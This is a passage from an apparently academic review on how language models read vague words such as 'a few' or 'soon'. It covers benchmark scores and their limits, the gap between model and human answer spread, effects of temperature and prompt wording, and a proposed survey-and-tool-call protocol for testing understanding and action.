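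The four models that Kenneweg and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest:

| | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit dates | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Relative to today | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Vague | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Kenneweg and colleagues conclude that models have the most trouble with vague expressions. The scores overstate that trouble, because a perfect model could get full marks on the explicit questions but not on the vague ones. Suppose 75% of raters accept "a long time ago" for an event. The best answer, "yes", agrees with only 75% of them, so no model can score above 0.75. The same limit applies when the median rating is 0.75.

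For a yes-or-no question, the best possible score is the larger of P and 1 − P. If the values of P were spread evenly from 0 to 1, a perfect model would average 0.75. The scoring method therefore accounts for part of the gap between 0.84 and 0.39, though probably not all of it.

A fairer comparison would divide each score by the best possible score. Belem and colleagues did this with their own measure and found that GPT-4 reached 88% of the maximum and Gemini 92%.

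Accuracy on the vague questions also fell between the shortest and the longest lists, by 19 points for Llama 3 8B and by 34 points for GPT-4. Accuracy on the explicit questions fell by 10 to 18 points, so some of the errors came from searching the list and not from misreading a word. TRAVELER scores only which answer the model chooses. A model that matched the raters by saying "yes" 75% of the time would average 0.625 on the risotto question, less than one that always said "yes". To test understanding as well, researchers could ask the model for the probability that people would accept the expression and score that probability against the ratings.

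### What can distort a comparison

If a model is asked a hundred times what "a few" means, its answers are a hundred draws from one system, and the easiest mistake is to treat them as answers from a hundred people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) examines the assumption, behind studies that use language models as survey respondents, that a model told to answer as a certain kind of person draws an answer at random from such people. If that were true, the model's answers should vary about as much as theirs.

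Models' answers usually vary less than people's. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), models' answers to a questionnaire item typically had 24% to 59% of the standard deviation of people's answers. According to the study, the models' error is a bias, so it does not shrink as researchers add more simulated respondents. For example, a thousand runs could establish very precisely that a model reads "a few" as 3.2 on average, even if people mean 3.7.

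A model's score can be mistaken for a success if it isn't compared with human data and simple baselines. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models fill in a questionnaire as real Lithuanian employees would. The best model scored 0.81 for similarity to the human data. A statistical formula fitted to other employees' answers scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89.

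*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes three ways to estimate a model's distribution over possible answers: reading the probability it gives each answer, asking it for 30 sample answers in a row, and asking it to state the percentages. The probabilities from the first method are usually much more concentrated than people's opinions, and earlier research that the study cites found that stated percentages matched people best. However, an assistant doesn't state percentages before acting on a request, so a good result on that test doesn't guarantee good actions.

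Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, also changes the spread of answers, but not predictably. When Belem and colleagues raised it from 0 to 1, the width of the middle half of the answers grew by 35 points for GPT-4o and by about 4 for ChatGPT, but hardly changed for GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. GPT-4o's average on statements with a known truth value fell by 20 points, so temperature can shift the centre too.

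Other studies differ on how much temperature matters. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), two models gave almost the same answer every time to some survey questions at low temperatures. At higher temperatures, their answers matched people's more closely, but more of them were invalid. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) tested a Mistral model at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 and found little practical difference. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), a small model's answers did not follow the distributions they were supposed to, and the best single temperature closed only 13% of the gap. Adjusting the temperature until the spread of answers looks human is therefore not a reliable fix, and it would not help an assistant that has to choose one number.

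Prompts can push a model towards particular answers. Petridis and colleagues mentioned a coin flip in their prompt, which may have influenced the answers for "possible". Belem and colleagues' prompt contained two solved examples, one with the answer 0 and one with the answer 100. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites research in which models' survey answers changed with the order and labels of the options. Montero and colleagues shuffled the options in each trial to guard against this. If the options for "a few" are 2, 3, 4 and 5, a model that would otherwise have answered 8 can't give that answer. Options influence people as well, so giving people and models the same ones makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show what either would say freely.

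Finally, a narrow group of raters can make a model look better or worse than it is. Belem and colleagues recruited only people in the United States whose first language was English. They also removed 5 of the 99 participants in their main survey because those participants' answers barely matched the order in which the group ranked the expressions. Their threshold was low and probably caught only careless answers, but a stricter filter would remove real disagreement and make people look more alike. Averaging also hides disagreement, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge about their ratings of images.

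Small groups add noise too. If we drew two groups of 50 people from the population in the worked example, the Wasserstein distance between them would average about 0.14. A model that is 0.14 away from one such group may be as close to it as another group of people would be.

### A protocol

The test outlined here would measure both understanding and action for three kinds of vague word. The numbers are suggestions.

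A test can use twelve expressions in three sets of four. "A couple", "a few", "several" and "many" cover amounts; "in a minute", "soon", "in a while" and "later" cover delays; and "slightly", "moderately", "significantly" and "drastically" cover changes. Each set has ten contexts, some in which people expect small values and some in which they expect large ones, for a total of 120 combinations of expression and context. All the contexts should be requests, such as "Send me a few photos from the trip", rather than reports of facts. The test should also include control requests with an exact number, and others with no word for the amount or time, to show what the model does by default.

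A survey could recruit 800 adults for each language, of different ages, regions and levels of education. Each person would see each of the 30 contexts once, with one of its four expressions, so that nobody could compare the expressions and exaggerate the differences. This would give 200 answers for each combination of context and expression, or 24,000 per language. Participants would give the number they have in mind, or say that they have none, and then the lowest and highest values they would accept. Asking 100 of them again two weeks later would show how consistent their answers are.

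A study should include at least three languages, one of them with relatively few speakers. Native speakers should write the requests instead of translating them from English, and researchers should compare the model's answers in each language only with answers from people who speak it.

Researchers can test both how a model understands a vague phrase and how it acts on one. To test understanding, they can ask the model what percentage of people would mean each number, and ask for a range that should contain 80% of the numbers people mean. To test action, they can give the model the request and a tool that requires an exact value, then record the value and whether the reply mentions it. Every prompt should have five wordings, and each action prompt should be run ten times at the default temperature and ten times at the lowest one, for a total of 12,000 tool calls per language. Estimates of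 how far the results generalise should treat the contexts as the sample, not the runs.

Then score the results separately:

| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Order | Rank correlation between the model's and people's averages in each context |
| Centre | Model's median minus people's median, keeping the sign |
| Spread | Wasserstein distance between the model's stated percentages and people's answers |
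| Adjustment to context | Coverage of the 80% ranges in each context |
| Action | Share of people whose acceptable range includes the model's value, and the average cost of the misses |

Researchers can measure errors in delays on a logarithmic scale, so that choosing 30 minutes instead of 15 counts as much as choosing two hours instead of one. For amounts, they can divide each error by people's median in that context, because an error of two matters more for houses than for photos. They can then score the errors twice, once with both directions equally bad and once with one direction five times as bad, and tell the model which case applies. A model that chooses the same value in both cases is not taking the consequences into account.

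Researchers should compare every score with two reference points. One is the distance between two random halves of the human sample, which estimates how close a perfect model could get. The other is the score of a program that gives people's median answer for an expression, whatever the context. If the program scores as well as the model, the model's score is not evidence that it can use context.

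Surveys cannot show what people accept in real use, so the last step is a trial with users who agree to take part. An assistant could randomly give three options to some people who ask for "a few" and five to others, then record how often each group asks for more or complains of too many. If the two groups respond alike, that result shows only that the difference did not bother them, not that they meant either number.
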